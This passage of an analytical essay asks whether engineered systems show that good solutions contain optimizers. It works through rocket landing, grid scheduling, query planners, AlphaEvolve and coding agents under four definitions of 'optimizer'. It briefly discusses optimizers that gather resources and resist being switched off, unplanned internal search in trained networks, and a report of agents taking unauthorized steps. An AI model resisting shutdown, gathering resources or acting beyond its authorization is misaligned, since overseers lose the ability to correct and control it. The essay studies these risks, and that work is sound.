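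Other products contain simple feedback. Glielmo (2014), in *Success Stories*, describes an anti-lock braking system that can release the brake by closing an inlet valve and opening an outlet valve, which lowers the pressure. The system acts on a few valves for a few seconds, and the driver decides where the car goes.

### Landing a rocket by optimization

The Falcon 9 rocket is a machine that searches while it runs. Its first stage has to return from the edge of space and land upright on a small pad or ship. In *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* (2016), Lars Blackmore, who worked on the landings at SpaceX, explains that the rocket must work out a path to its target in a fraction of a second. It crashes if it finds no workable path in time, and it may run out of fuel and crash if the path it finds uses too much.

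The natural form of this problem is hard to solve reliably because a rocket engine has a minimum thrust as well as a maximum. Let T be the thrust, including its direction, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the limits on its size:

ρ₁ ≤ |T| ≤ ρ₂

Full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right are both allowed, but their average, zero thrust, is not. A set with gaps like this is not convex, and a solver can get stuck at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

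Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen found a way around this in *Convex Programming Approach to Powered Descent Guidance for Mars Landing* (2007). They added a variable σ and replaced the condition with two others:

|T| ≤ σ and ρ₁ ≤ σ ≤ ρ₂

Fuel use now depends on σ instead of |T|. The new conditions have no gap, so the problem becomes convex after some further changes to handle the rocket's decreasing mass. They also allow plans that the original problem forbids, such as one that sets the thrust to zero but counts fuel use at the minimum thrust. Açıkmeşe and Ploen proved that, under certain conditions, |T| always equals σ in the best plan, so the convex problem has the same solution as the original.

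Blackmore says that SpaceX uses CVXGEN, a program that writes fast custom solvers, to produce flight code for onboard convex optimization. This is good evidence that Falcon 9 contains internal search. SpaceX has published much less about details such as exactly what quantity the solver minimizes and how its plans combine with the simpler feedback that steers the engines.

The Apollo lunar modules landed with far less computation. They calculated the acceleration they needed largely from a polynomial formula, as Allan Klumpp describes in *Apollo Lunar Descent Guidance* (1974). Not every powered landing requires search, then, but search becomes more useful when the vehicle must reach a precise spot with little spare fuel and may start from a wide range of positions.

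### Savings on the power grid

Some of the largest financial gains claimed for optimization come from electricity grids. Unit-commitment programs, which choose the power stations to run in each hour, are central to MISO's electricity markets across much of the American Midwest. In *MISO Unlocks Billions in Savings Through the Application of Operations Research for Energy and Ancillary Services Markets* (2012), Brian Carlson and colleagues estimate that the region saved between $2.1 billion and $3.0 billion from 2007 to 2010.

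The estimate doesn't isolate the value of the search, because MISO's markets also let utilities share reserve capacity and coordinate across a larger area, and the utilities had already used software to schedule their own plants. But it shows that companies and regulators have entrusted a very large engineered system to a program that searches, and that the system's operator credits the program with much of the benefit.

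### Compilers and query planners

Software contains both fixed rules and search, sometimes within the same program. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often call it an "optimizing compiler", though it makes many of its improvements by applying fixed rules. It might replace 2 × 3 with 6, or multiplication by eight with a faster shift of the number's binary digits.

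Other parts of a compiler compare alternatives. The documentation for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, describes a component that rewrites loops to process several numbers at once. The component estimates the efficiency of different options to decide how many numbers to process together. This is a very short search with an explicit score.

Henry Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) used a more ambitious search, trying sequences of instructions in order of length until it found the shortest one that did a given job. It found a way to calculate whether a number is positive, negative or zero in four instructions, with no branches. But the number of sequences grows so quickly with length that the method works only for tiny programs.

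Torbjörn Granlund and Richard Kenner (1992) built a similar program and put the short sequences it found into the GNU C compiler, which could then use them without repeating the search. Explicit MPC similarly replaces a solver with a precomputed table.

Databases rely on search much more directly. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers with 100 orders each, and someone asks for every order from customers in Leeds. The database could match all one million orders to their customers and keep those from Leeds. Or it could find the 200 customers in Leeds first and look up only their 20,000 orders. Both plans give the same answer, but the second usually takes far less work.

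A query planner estimates the computing resources such plans would use and runs the most efficient one it finds. Patricia Selinger and colleagues at IBM described the standard approach in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* (1979). Their planner finds the most efficient way to combine each pair of tables, uses those results to find the most efficient way to combine three, and continues until it has included every table. This takes too long with many tables, so PostgreSQL by default switches to a genetic algorithm when a query involves 12 or more. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters good plans.

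These planners easily meet the search definition, and they are extremely common. SQLite is a small database with a planner of this kind. Its developers say that it is on every iPhone and Android phone and that there are probably more than a trillion SQLite databases in use. That figure counts databases rather than running planners, so it can't be used directly in a census of optimizers. Still, a census that began with phones would make search look much more common than one that began with refinery valves.

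### What a strong search process returned

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) is a more direct test of what a good solution contains, because it searches for programs and reports the best ones. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to improve how Google assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Each job needs some processor time and some memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is "stranded" because no further job can use it. AlphaEvolve started from the existing rule and tested new ones in a simulator built on records of past workloads.

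The rule it returned is only a few lines long. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and they equal 2 only when c and m are the same. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use up both resources in proportion.

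Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 8 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5, so the score is −3. On a machine with 4 cores and 32 gigabytes free, c is 0.5 and m is 0.125, so the score is about −4.9. The first machine ranks higher because the job would leave the second with 28 gigabytes of free memory but only 2 free cores.

Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide, which is the company's own figure. They say they preferred the rule to a deep reinforcement learning solution because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy.

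A powerful search had therefore produced a good formula that doesn't plan, since it doesn't simulate future jobs or try out arrangements of them. But the formula is only part of a scheduler. The surrounding system uses scores like this one to compare machines, much as the Linux scheduler compares deadlines. The researchers had also asked for a scoring rule, so the result is weak evidence of what AlphaEvolve would have returned if asked for an entire scheduler.

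For mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues often had the same system improve a search algorithm, which then had a fixed amount of time to look for a mathematical object. One such algorithm used gradient descent to find a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. A search program suited this task because it could run for a long time and needed to succeed only once, whereas the data centre needed a quick decision for every job.

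An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaDev, also produced solutions that do not search. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes how AlphaDev searched for short sequences of processor instructions to sort a few numbers. The results were fixed routines, which LLVM's developers added to its standard C++ library. Together, the cases suggest that a search process produces another search process when the task rewards one and the researchers' setup allows it. They are too few, and too dependent on how the researchers framed each task, to show how often that would happen with open-ended problems.

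### Agents built on language models

By 2026 companies were also selling agents built on language models. A coding agent, for example, receives a request in ordinary language, reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Its user can give it a different task by typing another sentence, whereas an engineer who wants a refinery's MPC to control something new has to build a new model.

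Such an agent uses feedback, and it often produces several attempts and keeps the one that passes. This search may take place in the text and programs the agent writes, where an engineer can read it. Determining whether the language model also searches internally requires experiments like those researchers have done on chess and Sokoban networks.

These agents are now in commercial use. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that some agents had taken steps that year that nobody had authorized.

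## Whether the argument from engineering survives each definition

According to the argument from engineering, if good solutions tended to contain optimizers, engineers would have built many by now, and they have built few. Whether they have built few depends on which machines count as optimizers, and researchers disagree about that. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned rival definitions alongside his own.

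### Eight devices under four definitions

The table applies the four definitions to eight devices. Online MPC is ordinary MPC, which runs a solver before every move. The grid scheduler is a unit-commitment program, and the language-model agent is a coding agent that runs commands and reads the results.

| Device | Feedback | Search | Adaptation | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
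| Thermostat | Yes | No | Mild changes only | No |
| PID controller | Yes | No | Mild changes only | No |
| Explicit MPC | Yes | No | Mild changes only | No |
| Online MPC | Yes | Yes | Mild changes only | No |
| SAT solver | No | Yes | No | Depends on the formula |
| Grid scheduler | Only with its operators | Yes | Only with its operators | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes in its text, unknown inside the model | Many changes | Depends on the task |

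Several of these verdicts are disputable. The bottle cap is a hard case in the feedback column because, as *Defining optimization* points out, capping an open bottle drastically reduces the number of places where the water could end up. However, the cap can't return water that has already spilled.

The SAT solver is disputed for a different reason. Flint's *The ground of optimization* describes a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent and still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs. Some solvers might recover from a changed guess too, but they would only be restoring a number in a computer's memory. The feedback definition is about steering a device's surroundings, and a SAT solver has no way to check what happens after it returns its answer. Similarly, if a generator breaks down, the grid scheduler doesn't change its schedule until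 it receives new data and runs again, although the scheduler and its operators together do correct for the breakdown.

Under the search definition, a PID controller's integral term can take the same steps as gradient descent, but the controller doesn't store an objective or compare candidates. Explicit MPC completes its search before the controller starts running. The SAT solver's objective is crude but explicit.

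A "mild" change in the adaptation column means a stronger or weaker actuator. A thermostat runs a more powerful boiler for less time. Both kinds of MPC would still bring the water tank to its target with a pump up to nearly four times as strong as the one they were designed for. The thermostat, the PID controller and both kinds of MPC push the wrong way if someone reverses the actuator. The language-model agent copes with many more changes, because it can read an error message and try another command. But it can't adapt to a change it has no way of noticing, such as a faulty test that passes no matter what the code does.

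The SAT solver's entry in the reach column depends on whether its formula describes a dinner party or the world economy. The grid scheduler affects millions of people but plans only a day or two ahead. An agent that fixes one bug has little reach, while one told to make a company profitable over five years would have a great deal, even if it did the job badly.

### If an optimizer is anything that corrects disturbances

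Under the feedback definition, the objection fails because engineering is full of thermostats, cistern valves and PID loops. Nearly every machine that has to hold something steady uses feedback. But Flint notes that most computer programs don't recover from interference. If someone overwrites a variable while a web server is answering a request, the server will probably crash or return the wrong page. A survey restricted to office software might therefore find few optimizers.

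The surviving claim is only that the best solutions to open-ended problems tend to include something that corrects disturbances, as a cistern valve does. This is not alarming, and people who worry about AI have something more powerful in mind.

They could reply that correction comes in degrees. Flint compares a ball rolling into a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but a capable robot would lift it over, so the ball and robot together resist more kinds of interference. A much more capable machine might also resist a person who tried to switch it off. That would be alarming, but only because of the range of disturbances the machine could overcome. We can't infer from the number of thermostats how wide that range has to be in a good solution to an open-ended problem.

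### If an optimizer is anything that searches

Under the search definition, the evidence for the premise that engineering contains few optimizers is mixed. Among individual controllers in process plants, fixed rules vastly outnumber solvers, but solvers set the targets for many of those rules. Power grids, databases and the Falcon 9 all rely on search. The useful question is whether harder problems call for more search.

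Rocket landings suggest that tighter requirements lead engineers to use optimization. The Apollo lunar modules steered mostly by formula, while the Falcon 9, which has to hit a small pad with little spare fuel, solves an optimization problem on the way down. But the Falcon 9 also had the benefit of nearly half a century of progress in computing, so it might use optimization mainly because its designers had enough computing power.

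A refinery offers a fairer comparison, because its controllers work at the same site in the same period. A fixed rule holds one temperature. A solver chooses dozens of setpoints for a distillation unit, and a larger one schedules tanks and deliveries. Search becomes more common as a decision covers more interacting quantities. Larger decisions also allow more computing time, which could explain part of this pattern but not all of it, since the Falcon 9 has only a fraction of a second to search for a path.

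The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres is evidence on the other side, because it is a short formula even though the problem involves a huge number of machines and jobs. Size alone evidently isn't enough to make search worthwhile inside every part. It seems to matter more whether one decision changes the best choice for many others, and whether a simple rule captures most of that effect.

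Even if harder bounded problems require more search, nobody has a comparable set of open-ended problems to test whether the same trend holds for them. Assuming it does is reasonable but still a guess.

The engineering record also gives little support to the most worrying part of the claim, that optimizers emerge even when nobody intends them to. Engineers deliberately put the solvers into the refinery, the grid and the rocket. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in a search may even make an unplanned one less likely, because a trained network that can use a built-in tree search benefits less from developing its own. The Sokoban networks are much better evidence of unplanned search than the Falcon 9 is, because they developed a planning routine that their designers had not given them.

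### If an optimizer is anything that adapts

Under the adaptation definition, the result depends on which changes we test:

| Change | What copes with it | Does engineering contain few optimizers? |
|---|---|---|
| A somewhat stronger actuator | Most feedback controllers | No |
| A reversed actuator | Extremum seekers, some self-tuning regulators, some language-model agents | Yes, in most industries |
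| Any change whatever | Nothing, not even a person | Yes, because there are none |

The last test is useless for this argument. If nothing can pass it, no solution contains an optimizer, and we would know the claim is false by definition without examining any machines.

A problem is open-ended when nobody can list in advance all the situations that will come up. This helps us choose between the other two, because it means the relevant changes are ones the designer didn't plan for. The designer probably did plan for a stronger pump of a standard size. Reversed wiring is a better test, but only for a device whose designer never considered it.

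Few engineered devices qualify by this standard, so the factual premise of the objection seems true. But engineers often remove the need for adaptation instead of building it in. They can fit the heater with a plug that goes in only one way round, or prepare several sets of gains and switch between them as conditions change. Adaptive controllers are therefore rare because engineers foresee problems well and can easily send a technician to look at the ones they miss.

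### If an optimizer needs reach

The premise holds best under the reach definition. Bridges have no objective, each PID loop controls one quantity, and ordinary grid schedulers plan for a few days at most. A planning program that helps a utility decide which power stations to build comes closest to an exception. Its objective covers a whole region's electricity over several decades, but it can propose only stations that people have listed.

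The record contains few far-reaching optimizers, perhaps none, but that doesn't mean good solutions tend to lack them. A survey of transport in 1850 would have found no aeroplanes, and this would not have been evidence that aeroplanes are a poor way to cross an ocean.

Finding no such systems is evidence against a claim to the extent that this result is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, finding none is not evidence for or against the claim.

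Let *a* be the chance that engineers could have built a far-reaching optimizer at all during the period surveyed. Suppose that, if they could have, there is a 90 per cent chance that the record would contain one if the claim is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The probability of finding none is then 1 − 0.9*a* if the claim is true and 1 − 0.2*a* if it is false. The last column shows how confident someone should be after finding none, if they began by giving the claim a 50 per cent chance:

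| Chance that engineers could build one | Finding none, if the claim is true | Finding none, if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 0.99 | 49.8% |
| 10% | 91% | 98% | 0.93 | 48.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 90% | 0.61 | 37.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 80% | 0.13 | 11.1% |

The figures of 90 and 20 per cent are invented, but they hardly affect the first row. Even if they were 100 and 0 per cent, belief would fall only to 49.7 per cent.

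For most of the history of engineering, the first row is probably the closest. A far-reaching optimizer for an open-ended problem would have to forecast how many kinds of action, including ones nobody had listed for it, would affect much of the world. Until recently, no machine could do anything like that. The utility's planning program is a counterexample only if it counts as a far-reaching optimizer, and in that case the record isn't empty and the objection's factual premise is false.

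A stricter definition of reach doesn't help the objection either. According to *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, optimizing a whole system for a real-world objective takes more computation than the laws of physics allow, although evolution does something like it for genetic fitness. If reach required a machine to do this, *a* would be zero in every century. The claim would then be false because it described something impossible, regardless of the history of engineering.

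The evidence should improve because companies now sell agents that accept broad goals in ordinary language. If *a* approaches 100 per cent and good solutions still don't contain far-reaching optimizers, belief should fall from 50 towards 11 per cent. If such systems do appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and belief should rise from 50 to 82 per cent. But companies might build them whether or not the problems require them, because customers like to hand over a whole job. If that raised the 0.2 to 0.8, finding such systems would raise belief only to 53 per cent.

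### Who did the planning

The objection is stronger if it relies on engineers' successes rather than on the absence of far-reaching machines. Engineers have supplied cities with clean water and electricity without such machines, so those problems do not require them.

A town's water supply shows what the argument from engineering leaves out. Float valves and PID loops hold the water levels, and a scheduling program might run the pumps when electricity is cheap. None of them has a horizon longer than a few days. But at some point people noticed that the town was growing, estimated its water needs in thirty years, compared reservoir sites, raised the money and negotiated with landowners. Their objective had a wide scope and a long horizon, and they gathered resources to achieve it.

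The town solved its problem without a far-reaching machine, but it still needed far-reaching planning. Engineers divided an open-ended problem into bounded pieces, gave the machines the pieces they could handle, and left the rest to people. The same thing happens on a smaller scale at the refinery in Leuna, where staff choose the operating scenario, a choice that a real-time optimizer would make elsewhere.

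A defender of the objection can reply that a good solution divides a problem into parts. This reply draws mostly on Drexler, whose proposed AI system for engineering design has separate parts to discuss what the client wants, turn that into a specification, and generate and test designs. He points out that human engineers divide the work in much the same way. A single all-purpose agent would have to do the same tasks, but they would be hidden from view. If he is right, decomposition has a long record of success, and engineers have little reason to give it up when something more powerful becomes available.

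Drexler also denies that the people are there only because their work hasn't been automated yet. In medical research, for example, laws and institutional rules require human oversight of clinical work, so a system that left it out wouldn't have done the job. He also expects leaders to keep control of long-term strategy. Such decisions are seldom urgent, and a system able to make excellent decisions could just as well suggest excellent options and let someone choose.

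This is a good reply, but it has limits. Drexler himself expects competition to push people out of decisions where speed matters, such as financial trading and missile defence. He also warns, in his essay on open agencies, that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A very capable model could fill any or all of the roles. Splitting up a problem therefore limits what each part has to do, but not what goes on inside the part. A part with a bounded task may still search, so the reply supports the objection much more strongly under the reach definition than under the search definition.

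Someone also has to divide the problem into tasks. A town's engineers can't assign the task of finding a reservoir site until someone has realized that the town will need a reservoir. In Drexler's scheme, people do this work with advice from AI systems. A machine that took it over would need to keep track of the whole problem, as people do now.

The two sides partly agree here. Hubinger and colleagues cite Drexler's proposal and suggest that restricting systems to narrow tasks might make learned optimizers less likely while keeping the systems competitive with other approaches to AI. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the world's work will stay divided into narrow tasks once machines can divide it themselves.

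### Simple parts are easier to check

Engineers may also choose simple parts because they can verify them. Near its target, the stored rule for the water tank pumps out half of the excess every minute. One line of algebra proves that the error then halves each minute, for every starting level within the pump's limits. Nobody can give such a short proof for a large trained network. Drexler mentions a related benefit of modular systems, that engineers can see what each part does and trace a fault to it.

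If engineers select for ease of checking, the absence of optimizers from their designs may reflect that preference rather than poor performance. Suppose a fixed formula scores 90 for performance and a controller that searches scores 100. The engineer deducts 2 points from the formula and 15 from the searching controller for how hard each is to check, then chooses the formula, 88 to 85. A training process that selects only for performance would select the searching controller.

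Both choices are "best" by some standard, so whether the argument from engineering holds depends on which standard the claim uses. If a good solution is one that people can safely trust, the engineering record is relevant and supports using simple parts. If a good solution is whatever earns the highest reward in training, the record is a poor guide, because engineers never chose on that basis alone. Arbital's warning about reinforcement learning uses "best" in this second sense. The two standards don't always conflict. Google's data-centre rule, for example, was easier to understand than the learned alternative and also performed better.

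### Where a solution ends

Several of these disputes depend on whether "the solution" means the device alone, the device and its operators, or the device, its operators and its makers.

Flint imagines sealing a building crew into a chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and knocks down a wall, the crew rebuilds it the next day. The chamber as a whole is an optimizing system, but without the crew, the bricks and blueprint would never become a house.

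A town with a bridge is like the chamber. The bridge alone contains no optimizer under any of the four definitions. But if the solution includes the inspectors and the repair crew, it contains people who correct damage, compare options, adapt to surprises and plan years ahead. If designers count as part of a solution too, even a bottle cap includes an optimizer. The boundary can be drawn wider still, since *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes human beings as subject to several layers of optimization, from evolution to individuals, companies and countries.

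If the boundary includes the engineers as well as the device, the premise that engineering contains few optimizers is false under every definition, but only for the trivial reason that people are involved in solving hard problems. If the boundary includes only the device, the premise is often true, but the argument then leaves out most of the work of solving the problem.

The comparison with AI matters most where a machine takes over work that people used to do, so it has to draw the boundary of the system in the same place on both sides. A pump without its engineers is not a fair comparison for an AI system that would replace the engineers. Nor should a proposed AI service be treated as a lone planner if people would still set its goals and choose among its plans. Even with a consistent boundary, we can't tell from the past whether a machine that replaced the town's planners would have to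 plan in the way they did. The people who solved these problems did plan, which is some evidence that it would, but the evidence is weak because they are the only planners we have been able to observe.

### Changing the definition halfway through

Because the four definitions give such different verdicts, an argument can go wrong simply by moving from one to another. Someone defending the claim might reason as follows:

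1. Good engineering often contains optimizers, such as the MPC controllers in refineries.
2. Optimizers gather resources and resist being switched off.
3. So good solutions tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.

The first statement is true if an optimizer is anything that searches. The second is plausible only for systems that have both reach and suitable actions available. It is plainly false if "optimizers" means "devices that search for a good next move", because the water tank's predictive controller searches every minute but can only pump.

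Careful defenders of the claim add a step beyond search. Hubinger and colleagues say they are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. Veedrac's story adds the step through its plot, in which the text predictor's short program multiplies into a civilization of programs across a cluster of computers. After telling the story, Veedrac describes agents as the accessible tool with "existential reach". The story is fiction, but it openly describes how something small might acquire reach. Pointing to refineries in place of this step doesn't support the conclusion.

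Critics of the claim can make the opposite mistake by switching from the reach definition to one based on internal search. They might say that a refinery's MPC controller isn't an optimizer, because it only adjusts one unit within limits that people set, and that engineering therefore contains few optimizers. This is consistent with the reach definition. But it doesn't support the conclusion that training is unlikely to produce networks that search internally, because the count excludes machines that show how useful search can be.

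Drexler's work is easy to misuse in this way. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he contrasts two models of advanced AI. In the agent model, a system evaluates actions by a "global utility function" and by default pursues resources and autonomy. In the service model, it evaluates them by a "task objective function" and aims to complete the task. Both kinds of system score actions against a function, so the difference is how far the objective extends. That difference gives no reason to doubt that the services would search, and Drexler's own design system has a search at its core.

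A subtler version of the mistake can occur even within the search definition. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski points out that we can judge a controller with a search inside it either by how good its chosen plan is according to its own model or by how well it achieves its goal in the real world. The water tank's solver always finds the best plan for its model, but it misses the target when the model leaves out a steady inflow. Showing that a system is very good at searching therefore doesn't show that it is good at achieving goals in the real world.
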